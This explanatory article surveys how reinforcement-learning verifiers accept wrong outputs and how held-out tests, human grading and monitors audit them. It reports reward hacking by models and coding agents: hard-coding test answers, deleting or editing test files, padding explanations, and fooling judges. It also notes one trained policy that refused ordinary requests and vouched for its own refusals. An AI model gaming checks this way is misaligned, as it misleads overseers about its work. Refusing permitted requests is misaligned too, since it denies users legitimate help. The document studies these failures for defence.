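# Held-out tests and human grading as audits of reinforcement-learning verifiers

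## How verifiers reward wrong outputs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes many answers to a problem, the program marks each one as a pass or a fail, and training makes the passing answers more likely. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics, where the program compares a final answer with an answer key, and for coding, where it runs the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. The reward takes little computation, and no human has to grade the answers.

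The verifier, the program that marks answers during training, sometimes accepts wrong ones, and training reinforces them along with the right ones. An audit looks for these errors by judging rewarded outputs again with a check that did not set the reward, such as tests kept out of training or human graders.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of training into sampling, scoring, group normalization and update. The language model, which the literature calls the policy, produces a group of outputs for one prompt, such as eight solutions to the same programming problem. The verifier scores each output, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that scored above average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.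 The updated model generates the outputs for the next round.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used form of this comparison, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trained a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average. Each output gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

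advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training applies this one number to every token (word or word fragment) of the output, so it reinforces a faulty line in an accepted program as strongly as the correct lines around it.

Suppose a verifier accepts four programs in a group of eight. Three of the four are correct, and the fourth has a bug that none of the tests triggers. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation, computed over all eight, is also 0.5, so each accepted program, including the buggy one, has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one has −1. If the verifier had rejected the buggy program, the mean would have been 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, giving the three correct programs advantages of +1.29 and the buggy one −0.77. The verifier's error therefore reinforces the buggy program instead of discouraging it, and also weakens the reinforcement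 of the correct programs.

Verifier errors can do more harm on hard problems. If all eight programs in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that program's advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and it gets all of the group's positive reinforcement. This happened in an experiment on small coding models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in 12 to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed a larger set of tests.

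### What a verifier leaves unchecked

A verifier checks only a small part of what the task asks for. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so it passes a solution with nonsensical reasoning if that answer is right. A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, while the task asks for a program that works on every valid input. The exercises in MBPP, a common collection of short Python problems, come with about three tests each. Gupta and Joshi point out that even Lean, a system for checking formal proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what the statement's author intended.

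Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, deliberately built an extreme case. They asked a half-billion-parameter model to replace every digit in a sequence by given rules, but their verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so the model could pass by copying it. After a first stage of training on a mixture of right, copied and rejected answers, they ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier then accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows that a model can earn a nearly perfect reward while almost all its outputs are wrong, but not how often this happens elsewhere, because they planted the shortcut and demonstrated it to the model beforehand.

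### Honest mistakes and empty passes

Many wrongly accepted outputs are real attempts at the task. For example, a sorting function that drops duplicates will pass any test whose list has none. Zhang calls these natural false positives and contrasts them with engineered ones, which satisfy the check without attempting the task. Zhang reviews earlier studies in which programs hard-coded the answers to known test cases, overwrote the code that evaluated them, or defined an object that counts as equal to everything. "Engineered" describes the output and doesn't imply intent. The difference matters to an auditor because engineered outputs like these leave visible evidence in the code, whereas a natural false positive reads like any other solution.

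Errors also differ in whether they repeat. If a verifier's errors are random, every wrong output has the same chance of passing, and a second attempt is judged independently of the first. Other errors are persistent: a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass every time the policy produces it, and training will reward it each time. Fixed unit tests and answer-matching rules mostly make persistent errors, because they are deterministic. Much of the research on noisy rewards has nevertheless modelled random errors, which are easy to inject at a known rate.

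### Two ways to count the errors

People describe a verifier's wrong acceptances with two percentages that are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong outputs the verifier accepts divided by the number of all wrong outputs, while the false-accept share divides that same number by the number of all accepted outputs. The invented example below uses 1,000 outputs from before training and 1,000 from after it, with a verifier that accepts every correct output.

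| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs (all accepted) | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 400 | 200 of 500 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 40% |
| False-accept share | 20 of 620, or 3.2% | 200 of 700, or 28.6% |
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.70 while correctness has fallen from 60% to 50%. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the verifier's reward while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. A developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of further logging from the same verifier would reveal the problem.

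The verifier in the example did not change. Its false-positive rate rose eightfold because the policy now produces more of the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy at the time of measurement, and a rate measured before training can become inaccurate as training proceeds.

The false-accept share also depends on how often the policy is right. If the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong outputs, but the problems are harder and only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 45 of the 900 wrong outputs along with all 100 right ones. Of the 145 accepted outputs, 31% are then wrong. A verifier with a low false-accept share on easy problems can therefore have a much higher one on hard problems.

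Papers do not always make clear which error rate they report. Zhang gives a pooled "FP rate" of 15.30% for the original MBPP tests. Zhang's measure of how leaky a single task is divides by the number of programs that pass. If the pooled figure does the same, it is a false-accept share, but Gupta and Joshi restate it as the fraction of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is a false-positive rate. In both readings, "wrong" means "fails a larger set of tests", and on inspection only about half of such programs were actually wrong.

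### Which verifiers accept too much

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks "12/36" wrong because the answer key lists "1/3". It also cites an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. These false negatives waste correct outputs, but they do not add wrong ones to those examined in an audit of accepted outputs.

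Unit tests and model judges (language models prompted or trained to grade an answer) are more prone than rule-based checkers to accept wrong outputs. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The survey also cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker making repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure does not measure how often an ordinary policy would produce such a patch.

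The pattern has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects outputs depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to. One answer checker accepted any answer off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. Of the repair tests written by a language model, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. One trained reward model accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

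### Errors that training can find

How much harm a wrong acceptance does depends on whether it is random. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, purely by chance. A right output then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.2 that every output would get anyway, and what remains is a gap of 0.7 in favour of being right, where a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general the gap is

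J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a verifier accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Using a simplified model of GRPO, Rad and colleagues derived that wrong outputs die out when J is above zero, more slowly the smaller J is, and take over when J is below zero. Their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the same change at zero. Because training is finite, a low positive J can still reduce final scores. At J = 0.3, the survey lists scores of 14.6 and 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

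This reasoning does not apply to persistent errors. After training, the verifier in the table has a J of 0.6, well above zero, yet correctness fell. The 200 wrong outputs it accepts each earn the same reward of 1 as a right output, so training can shift probability towards them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. In one version, the verifier also accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and went on doing mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, by the survey's figures. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean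 verifier. The paper attributes the difference to how closely the rewarded habit goes with right answers and how often the untrained model already shows it. A habit that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse if it is common from the start, but tends to fade before training can build on it if it is rare.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted little about how training turned out. In another version, the verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the right value, and its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stalled. Limiting the accepted range to the half on one side of the right value reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start but made the outcome worse. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative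 rate near 100% but only delayed training, because one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi also find across their 58 studies that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This holds for some verifiers that nobody sabotaged. In one study, a model judge tended to reward stock opening phrases, and training raised the share of outputs consisting of the words "Thought Process:" to 94%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based verifiers for mathematics outperformed rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but were easier to hack once training began. However, the persistence of an error is not enough for a policy to learn to exploit it. Zhang's leaky MBPP tests repeatedly rewarded the same wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow within 400 training steps.

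The survey's finding rests on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Nearly all the error rates in the survey also come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't cover what a policy learns to produce later in training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that such measurements understate the exploitable errors, but note that nobody has yet measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

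## Why an audit needs its own source of correctness

To count wrongly accepted outputs, an auditor has to know which outputs are wrong. The verifier's labels don't provide this information, because every accepted output has the same label. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside knowledge of the task, no search of the other training data, such as the reward curve or shifts in the model's probabilities, is guaranteed to reveal which outputs are wrong.

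### The argument from the training record

The proof starts from the record of a training run, which contains the prompts, the sampled outputs, the verifier's labels and anything that can be computed from them, including the model's parameters, the probability of each output and the gradients. Moya and colleagues define the record this broadly so that better logging could not overturn their result. The record excludes only information about correctness from a source other than the verifier.

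Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so every rejected output is wrong, while an accepted output may be right or wrong. Any way of marking the accepted outputs as right or wrong therefore fits the verifier's record equally well. They call each such marking a compatible assignment. Ten accepted outputs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, compatible assignments, from all right to all wrong.

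The remaining premise is that training uses only the verifier's labels, never the true ones. Two runs could have the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random numbers, and differ only in which accepted outputs are correct. Both models would produce the same first output, the verifier would give it the same label, and training would make the same update. The models would therefore be identical at the start of the second step and every later one, so the two runs would end with identical records.

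Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and the three tests use lists of one, three and five numbers. For a list of even length, program A averages the two middle values and program B returns the lower one. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, A returns 2.5 and B returns 2. Both programs pass every test and earn a reward of 1. Which one is right depends on whether the task's author wanted the average or a value that occurs in the list. The training run would be the same in either case, so no one could tell from its record which program the author wanted.

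### Detecting, identifying and reducing errors

Moya and colleagues draw three conclusions from this. The first (Proposition 4.1) is about monitors, programs that read the record and are meant to raise an alarm when the verifier is accepting wrong outputs. A run in which every accepted output is correct and a matching run in which some are wrong produce the same record, so a monitor raises the alarm in both or in neither. A monitor that detects the problem 90% of the time would therefore also raise a false alarm 90% of the time in the matching error-free case.

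Proposition 4.2 supposes that the developer knows some accepted outputs are wrong and wants to find them. If an assignment labels some accepted outputs right and others wrong, swapping all those labels gives another compatible assignment. The swapped assignment also contains wrong outputs, so knowing that errors exist does not rule it out. A monitor gives program B the same label under both assignments, and that label is wrong under one of them. The monitor's error probabilities under the two assignments therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or higher.

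A developer may not need to find every wrong output if a change to training can make wrong outputs rarer. Proposition 4.3 covers selective control, which means reducing the probability of wrongly accepted outputs without reducing that of correct ones. An update that makes B less likely and A more likely achieves this if A is right. If B is right, the same update makes the correct program less likely and the wrong one more likely. No method that relies only on the record can guarantee selective control in both cases.

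This result also applies to a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The usual version penalizes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not steer it towards correct outputs. In the paper's idealized model of training, a policy that starts at 60% acceptance with a penalty weight of 1 can change its probability of a wrong acceptance by at most 45 percentage points. At a weight of 0.1, the limit exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out. A similar penalty, on changes in the relative probability of two accepted outputs, can pull the policy back towards the wrong output if the policy already favours the right one more strongly than the starting model did.

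### What the proof assumes

Real verifiers sometimes reject correct outputs, and answer matchers often do. The three results still hold, because allowing false rejections only adds compatible assignments and keeps the swapped pairs used in the proof. The assumption of no false rejections matters more when a developer tries to show that training has improved the policy. If the verifier rejects no correct outputs, a fall in wrong acceptances at a steady acceptance rate means that correct outputs have become more common. If it rejects some, the overall share of correct outputs can still fall, because the policy may be producing fewer of the correct outputs that the verifier rejects. An audit of accepted outputs alone would miss this loss.

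The other main assumption, that nobody knows anything about the task beyond the verifier's labels, is less realistic. Anyone who read the programs would dismiss some of the compatible assignments, such as one in which program A is wrong and a program that hard-codes the three test answers is correct. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor can succeed on a particular task, and that the proof can fail when knowledge of the task rules out one of the swapped assignments. They compare the problem to detecting attacks on a power grid, where different events can produce identical readings but a model of the grid's operation shows which of them would do damage.

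The theorem therefore allows for monitoring that works, but any guarantee must come from added knowledge, which an audit supplies directly. Each audited label rules out every assignment that disagrees with it, so auditing one of ten accepted outputs reduces the 1,024 possibilities to 512. That label alone gives no information about the other nine outputs. Generalizing to them requires random selection or some knowledge of what they have in common. Moya and colleagues also use audit labels to correct training.

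### Monitors that look for signs of cheating

Some monitors use knowledge of the task without judging each output in full. Moya and colleagues describe monitors that read the model's written reasoning and others that measure how much reasoning the model needs before its answer passes. The Grift method groups outputs by their gradients, then labels each group based on inspected examples. A simpler monitor could search programs for suspicious code, such as an object that compares as equal to everything.

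These monitors can examine far more outputs than human graders can, and some of the signs they look for are reliable. For example, no correct sorting function needs to redefine equality. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes two examples of such methods. In one study of judge-based rewards, a "judge-blind" auditing agent flagged all six runs in which reward hacking had occurred. In another study, researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences as the source of outside knowledge to find a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts. Reducing the advantage of outputs with that pattern cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of correct programs from 1.2% to 12.0%.

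However, each of these methods relies on an assumption about what wrong outputs look like. Each is in effect an audit with its own error rate, and measuring that rate requires outputs whose correctness someone has established another way. The errors can be large. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model detector for hacks by coding agents that scored 0.63 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, even when it could compare ten attempts at once. On what they call semantic hacks, it scored between 0.0 and 0.4.

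These monitors also tend to miss honest mistakes, which usually come with ordinary reasoning and code. The monitors can flag suspicious outputs for closer examination, but an auditor still needs another source of correctness to estimate how many accepted outputs are wrong.

### Degrees of independence

No audit is completely independent of the verifier, since both depend at least on the same task description. An auditor can still make the audit more independent in several ways, each of which removes a different kind of shared error.

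| What the audit keeps separate | Shared error that this removes |
|---|---|
| Answer key | A wrong reference answer |
| Answer extraction | A program that reads the wrong part of an output as the answer |
| Author | A misreading of the task that shapes both a solution and its test |
| Model family | A weakness common to related models |
| Use in reward or model selection | A fit between the chosen model and the audit |

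Human graders can remove several of these links at once, provided that they do not see the verifier's verdict.

An audit that uses the verifier's answer key will repeat the key's errors. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a common set of Python problems, are wrong. They also cite a study in which researchers found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. The same researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, and found that 16.4% were correct. Some of the reference answers were incomplete, and some checks had failed to recognize equivalent answers.

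In many training programs, one function extracts the answer, sets the reward and calculates the reported accuracy. If this function accepts any output that contains the right number anywhere, a policy can raise both its reward and its reported accuracy by writing down more numbers, and no measurement made with the same function will reveal the problem. According to the survey, the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Some policies also learned to add the formatting that a checker called Math-Verify looks for, which can raise their scores without improving their mathematics.

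A different extraction method may be no better than the original. In one audit, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to its reference. An auditor who switched from the looser configuration to the stricter one would count many correct outputs as ones the verifier should have rejected. Someone therefore has to inspect the disagreements before treating them as verifier errors.

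A coding agent may write a patch and the test for it in the same run. If it has misread the bug report, the test can repeat the mistake, and the wrong patch will pass. *ExecCritic* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the two jobs to separate agents. A test agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, and a program confirms that the test runs and fails on that code. The test then stays fixed while a repair agent, which can submit changes only to the source code, revises its patch.

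This arrangement stops the repair agent from changing the test to suit its patch. But both agents work from the same bug report, so an ambiguity in it can mislead both. A test can also fail on the old code without checking for the right behaviour in the new code. Because the repair agent uses the test's results while it works, the test cannot be an independent audit of the finished patch. *ExecCritic* leaves that audit to a separate official evaluator.

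Developers train their models on different data, so a judge from another company might make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this idea with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

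Kohli then measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated. A correlation (φ) of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that both judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

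Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not make the panel worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between families, compared with about 0.44 within them, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes.

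These figures mean that an auditor's second judge will often repeat the first one's mistakes. On average, the judges were wrong on about 32% of items. If two judges from different families both have that error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.389, the second will be wrong on about 59% of the items that the first got wrong, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. Even on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, 9.1% of the verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, that figure would be about 0.02%.

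Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, where the majority view may not be the only reasonable one. This ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate set of paired answers with fixed correct choices. Human panels did better, at an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but Kohli drew their labels from pooled responses and so could not measure individual annotators' habits. All these tasks involved classification or a choice between two answers, and Kohli notes that judges' errors may be more or less correlated when they review code.

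Training can produce outputs that fool a judge even when that judge is kept out of the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in general instruction-following tasks, which no program can check exactly. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to evaluate the policies, and they also used its scores to train the smaller judges that set the reward.

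The large judge's scores revealed the problem when the smaller judges scored without reasoning first. The policies' rewards rose towards the maximum, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, both rose. The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of the policies trained with a reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and vouched for its own refusals. This policy also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used to train the policy.

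The smaller reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the policies no longer scored well with the large judge, and the gap between the two scores returned. An auditor should therefore check whether one judge helped train the other, as well as whether their names differ. The GPT-4.1 result shows that the policies can deceive other judges too, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so it is weak evidence about judges from unrelated families. Policies built from two other starting models did worse on that benchmark.

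Choosing between models by their audit scores tends to inflate the chosen model's score, even if the audit never affected the reward. Suppose 20 saved versions of a model are each right on 60% of problems, and a developer tests each version on its own random set of 100. By chance alone, the best score will average about 69%. A developer who reports that score will overstate the chosen version's accuracy by about nine points on average. Testing the chosen version on new problems would remove this bias.

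### An exact oracle

For most tasks, even a well-separated audit can be wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate the true score. The task uses access rules of the kind that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. The rules allow or block each request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out the decision for every one.

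The language model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The program, or oracle, finds every minimal sufficient set. It then calculates precision, the share of the named features that belong to any of these sets, and recall, the share of the best-matching set that the explanation names. The true score combines the two and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision:

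F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features determine a decision, an explanation that names exactly those three gets a score of 1. An explanation that names those three and five others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it gets 0.55.

The researchers then made seven kinds of defective verifier. An outcome-only verifier checks the decision and ignores the explanation. A sufficiency verifier rewards explanations whose features are enough to settle the decision, so it does not penalize padding, and a recall-only verifier has a similar weakness. Of the other four, one misreads features at random, one merges similar features, one is missing an access rule, and one uses a language model to read the explanation.

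Before training, they tested most of these verifiers on constructed explanations of 60 requests, some accurate and others incomplete, padded or wrong. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, while the oracle scored every output. Before this training, the model's true score on unfamiliar rules was 0.731.

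| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True score after training (each run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Merges similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
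| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifiers with selection errors below 0.05 improved the model, and those above 0.13 made it worse. The outcome-only verifier ranked explanations no better than chance but did less damage than several others. Nearly every output gave the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps in which rewards differ, which a short trial run can estimate.

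For the same amount of this adjusted selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations also did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Under the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations, and in one run the average number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other run, the verifier gave a final score of 0.940 on unfamiliar rules, while the true score was 0.667.

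The audit also corrected the researchers' informal expectation that the policy would hack the language-model judge. They expected this because the judge gave generous scores at the start of training. On constructed explanations for the training rules, however, the judge had a selection error of 0.090 and slightly underrated explanations overall. The model trained against it finished at 0.865, about as high as the one trained against the exact oracle, though this was a single run.

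The formula linking the audit to damage was partly retrospective, because the researchers measured selection error on the training rules only after the first set of runs, though before they repeated the experiment with different software and models. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit could therefore identify a dangerous verifier in this task but could not predict how much harm it would do.

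Even this oracle depends on a program that reads which features an explanation names. Most of the defective verifiers use the same program, so if it misreads an explanation, they and the oracle could make the same error. The researchers checked the program with a language model but not with human readers. The choice of score can also hide a problem. On real access rules that the models had not seen, the model that had learned to pad had the highest F1 of any model tested, 0.779, because naming almost every feature happened to raise the score there. Its precision of 0.702, tied for the lowest, still showed the padding.

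## Held-out tests as an audit

Held-out tests suit tasks where a program can check the output, above all coding. The auditor splits an existing test suite before training or writes a second suite, and keeps the held-out tests away from the policy, the reward and the choice of model. Training uses only the other tests, usually called the visible tests, although a policy may know them only through the reward. The auditor then collects outputs that pass the visible tests, runs the held-out tests on the same outputs and compares the results:

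gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

If the reward requires an output to pass every visible test, accepted outputs have a visible pass rate of 100%, and the gap is the share of held-out tests they fail. This can differ widely from the share of outputs that are wrong. For example, running 100 accepted programs on ten held-out tests each gives 1,000 test runs. If ten programs fail one test each, the gap is one percentage point, but 10% of the programs have failed a test. If one program fails all ten tests, the gap is still one point, but only 1% of the programs have failed. An auditor who wants the false-accept share should therefore count the outputs that fail at least one held-out test.

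### What else a gap can mean

A failed held-out test reveals a wrongly accepted output only if the test is correct and checks something the task requires.

The held-out tests may also be harder than the visible ones. Suppose each of a program's three features works in 90% of uses, independently of the others. If each visible test uses one feature and each held-out test uses all three, the program will pass 90% of the visible tests and 73% of the held-out tests. The gap is 17 points, even though the program is not overfitted to the visible tests. Measuring the gap before training as well helps to separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty, because a difference in difficulty would already produce a gap then.

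An ambiguous task can also produce a gap. In the earlier median example, one of the two programs would fail a held-out test that uses a list of even length, even if that program did what the task's author wanted.

Finally, the tests may be faulty, with a wrong expected output or an input that the task rules out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accepted programs are wrong, and that a held-out suite catches 60 of them but also fails 3% of the correct programs, or 27. The suite fails 87 programs in total, which is close to the true count of 100, but nearly a third of those failures are false alarms, and 40 wrong programs remain undetected.

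### Splitting an existing suite

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used the simplest design, a random split. The study held out 30% of the tests for each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, up to ten tests per problem, and gave the problems to three coding agents. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could read, run and edit the remaining tests, which made it easy to pass them without solving the problem. The study did not train any models, so it measures how finished agents behave when they can see the tests.

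Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues read them and classed seven as reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers in the program. Another three used rules of thumb that worked on many inputs but did not solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts; three were too slow and one missed an edge case. The researchers counted these four as false alarms because they were looking for reward hacking, but an audit of wrong acceptances would count them as correct detections.

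The held-out tests also missed some faulty programs. Three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions to clearly stated problems passed both sets of tests because no input in the full collection exposed their faults. Holding out a random part of a test suite can catch memorized answers, but it can't catch faults that the whole suite misses.

Gabor and colleagues compared the split with two other automatic methods. One looked for changes to the test files. It found one edited test script and five deleted ones, all by Gemini, but none of these changes let a wrong program pass. The other used a model judge, which read the problem and the final program. On the 145 clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed cases. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, it raised two false alarms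 and missed two confirmed cases. Held-out tests added so little to the judge's findings that the researchers left them out when they later compared seven models in a common setup.

The comparison favours the judge in two ways. Human reviewers examined the 27 submissions that an automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so they would probably have missed a hack that evaded every method. They also confirmed only 12 cases, all in short contest programs, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger codebases. The judge was also used to detect hacks rather than wrong programs. GPT-5 correctly classed the four honest failures as legitimate attempts, so an auditor who relied on it to find wrong programs would have missed all four.

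Anthropic uses a similar pair of measures in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to Gabor and colleagues, the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports results on a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4's hacking rate was 5% by held-out tests and 14% by an automatic classifier, while Sonnet 4.5's was 1% by both. It is unclear from the card whether the 5% is a share of all attempts or only of those that passed the visible tests. The choice can double the rate. In Gabor and colleagues' own experiment, submissions that passed only the visible tests made up 4.2% of all Sonnet 4's submissions on clearly stated problems, but 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. Anthropic also gave no data on the accuracy of its detection methods.

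### Writing a larger suite

An auditor needs tests from another source to find errors that the visible suite's author did not anticipate. Zhang, for instance, used MBPP+, a much larger set of tests for the MBPP exercises. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, automated the writing of such suites for contest problems. They report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, they report that 46% of the passing programs give correct answers but are too slow to pass human-written tests.

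Their method uses the language model GPT-4o to create several kinds of test input. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes a program that generates random inputs within the problem's limits. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each answer so that the tests don't almost all have the same one. It also describes plausible but flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would break them. Another generated program discards inputs that violate the problem's rules.

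The expected outputs come from human-written solutions. The researchers ran up to eight of these on every input and accepted the results if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in model fees.

To evaluate the suites, He and colleagues had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. They treated the results of the contest sites' official tests as correct. They also tested human-written programs for 800 problems. They report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The table shows the false-accept share, which is 100% minus precision, for two of the models and for the human programs. HardTests is the new collection of problems with tests, and TACO is another such collection.

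| Source of programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all levels | 39.0% | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | 82.2% | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o, all levels | 12.3% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o, hardest problems | 36.7% | 42.3% | 17.6% |
| Human contestants, all levels | 18.5% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

The "all levels" figures average four difficulty levels equally, so they are not the share of all accepted programs that were wrong. The new tests roughly halved the false-accept share for both models. Most of the gain came from the generators. With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 57.6% of the accepted programs from the smaller model were wrong. Adding random and category-based generators reduced this to 35.3%, and adding inputs aimed at flawed solutions reduced it to 20.8%.

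On human-written programs, the new suite was slightly worse than TACO's at rejecting wrong programs, but it also rejected fewer correct ones. He and colleagues attribute the difference between the results on human and model programs partly to speed. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the human ones, and large generated inputs are good at exposing slow programs. How much a larger suite reveals therefore depends on which mistakes a policy makes.

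The researchers designed the suite for use as a reward and trained a four-billion-parameter model against it, so an audit of that model would need different tests. After this training, the model solved 39.4% of 105 new problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.0% after training against TACO's tests and 38.5% before training.

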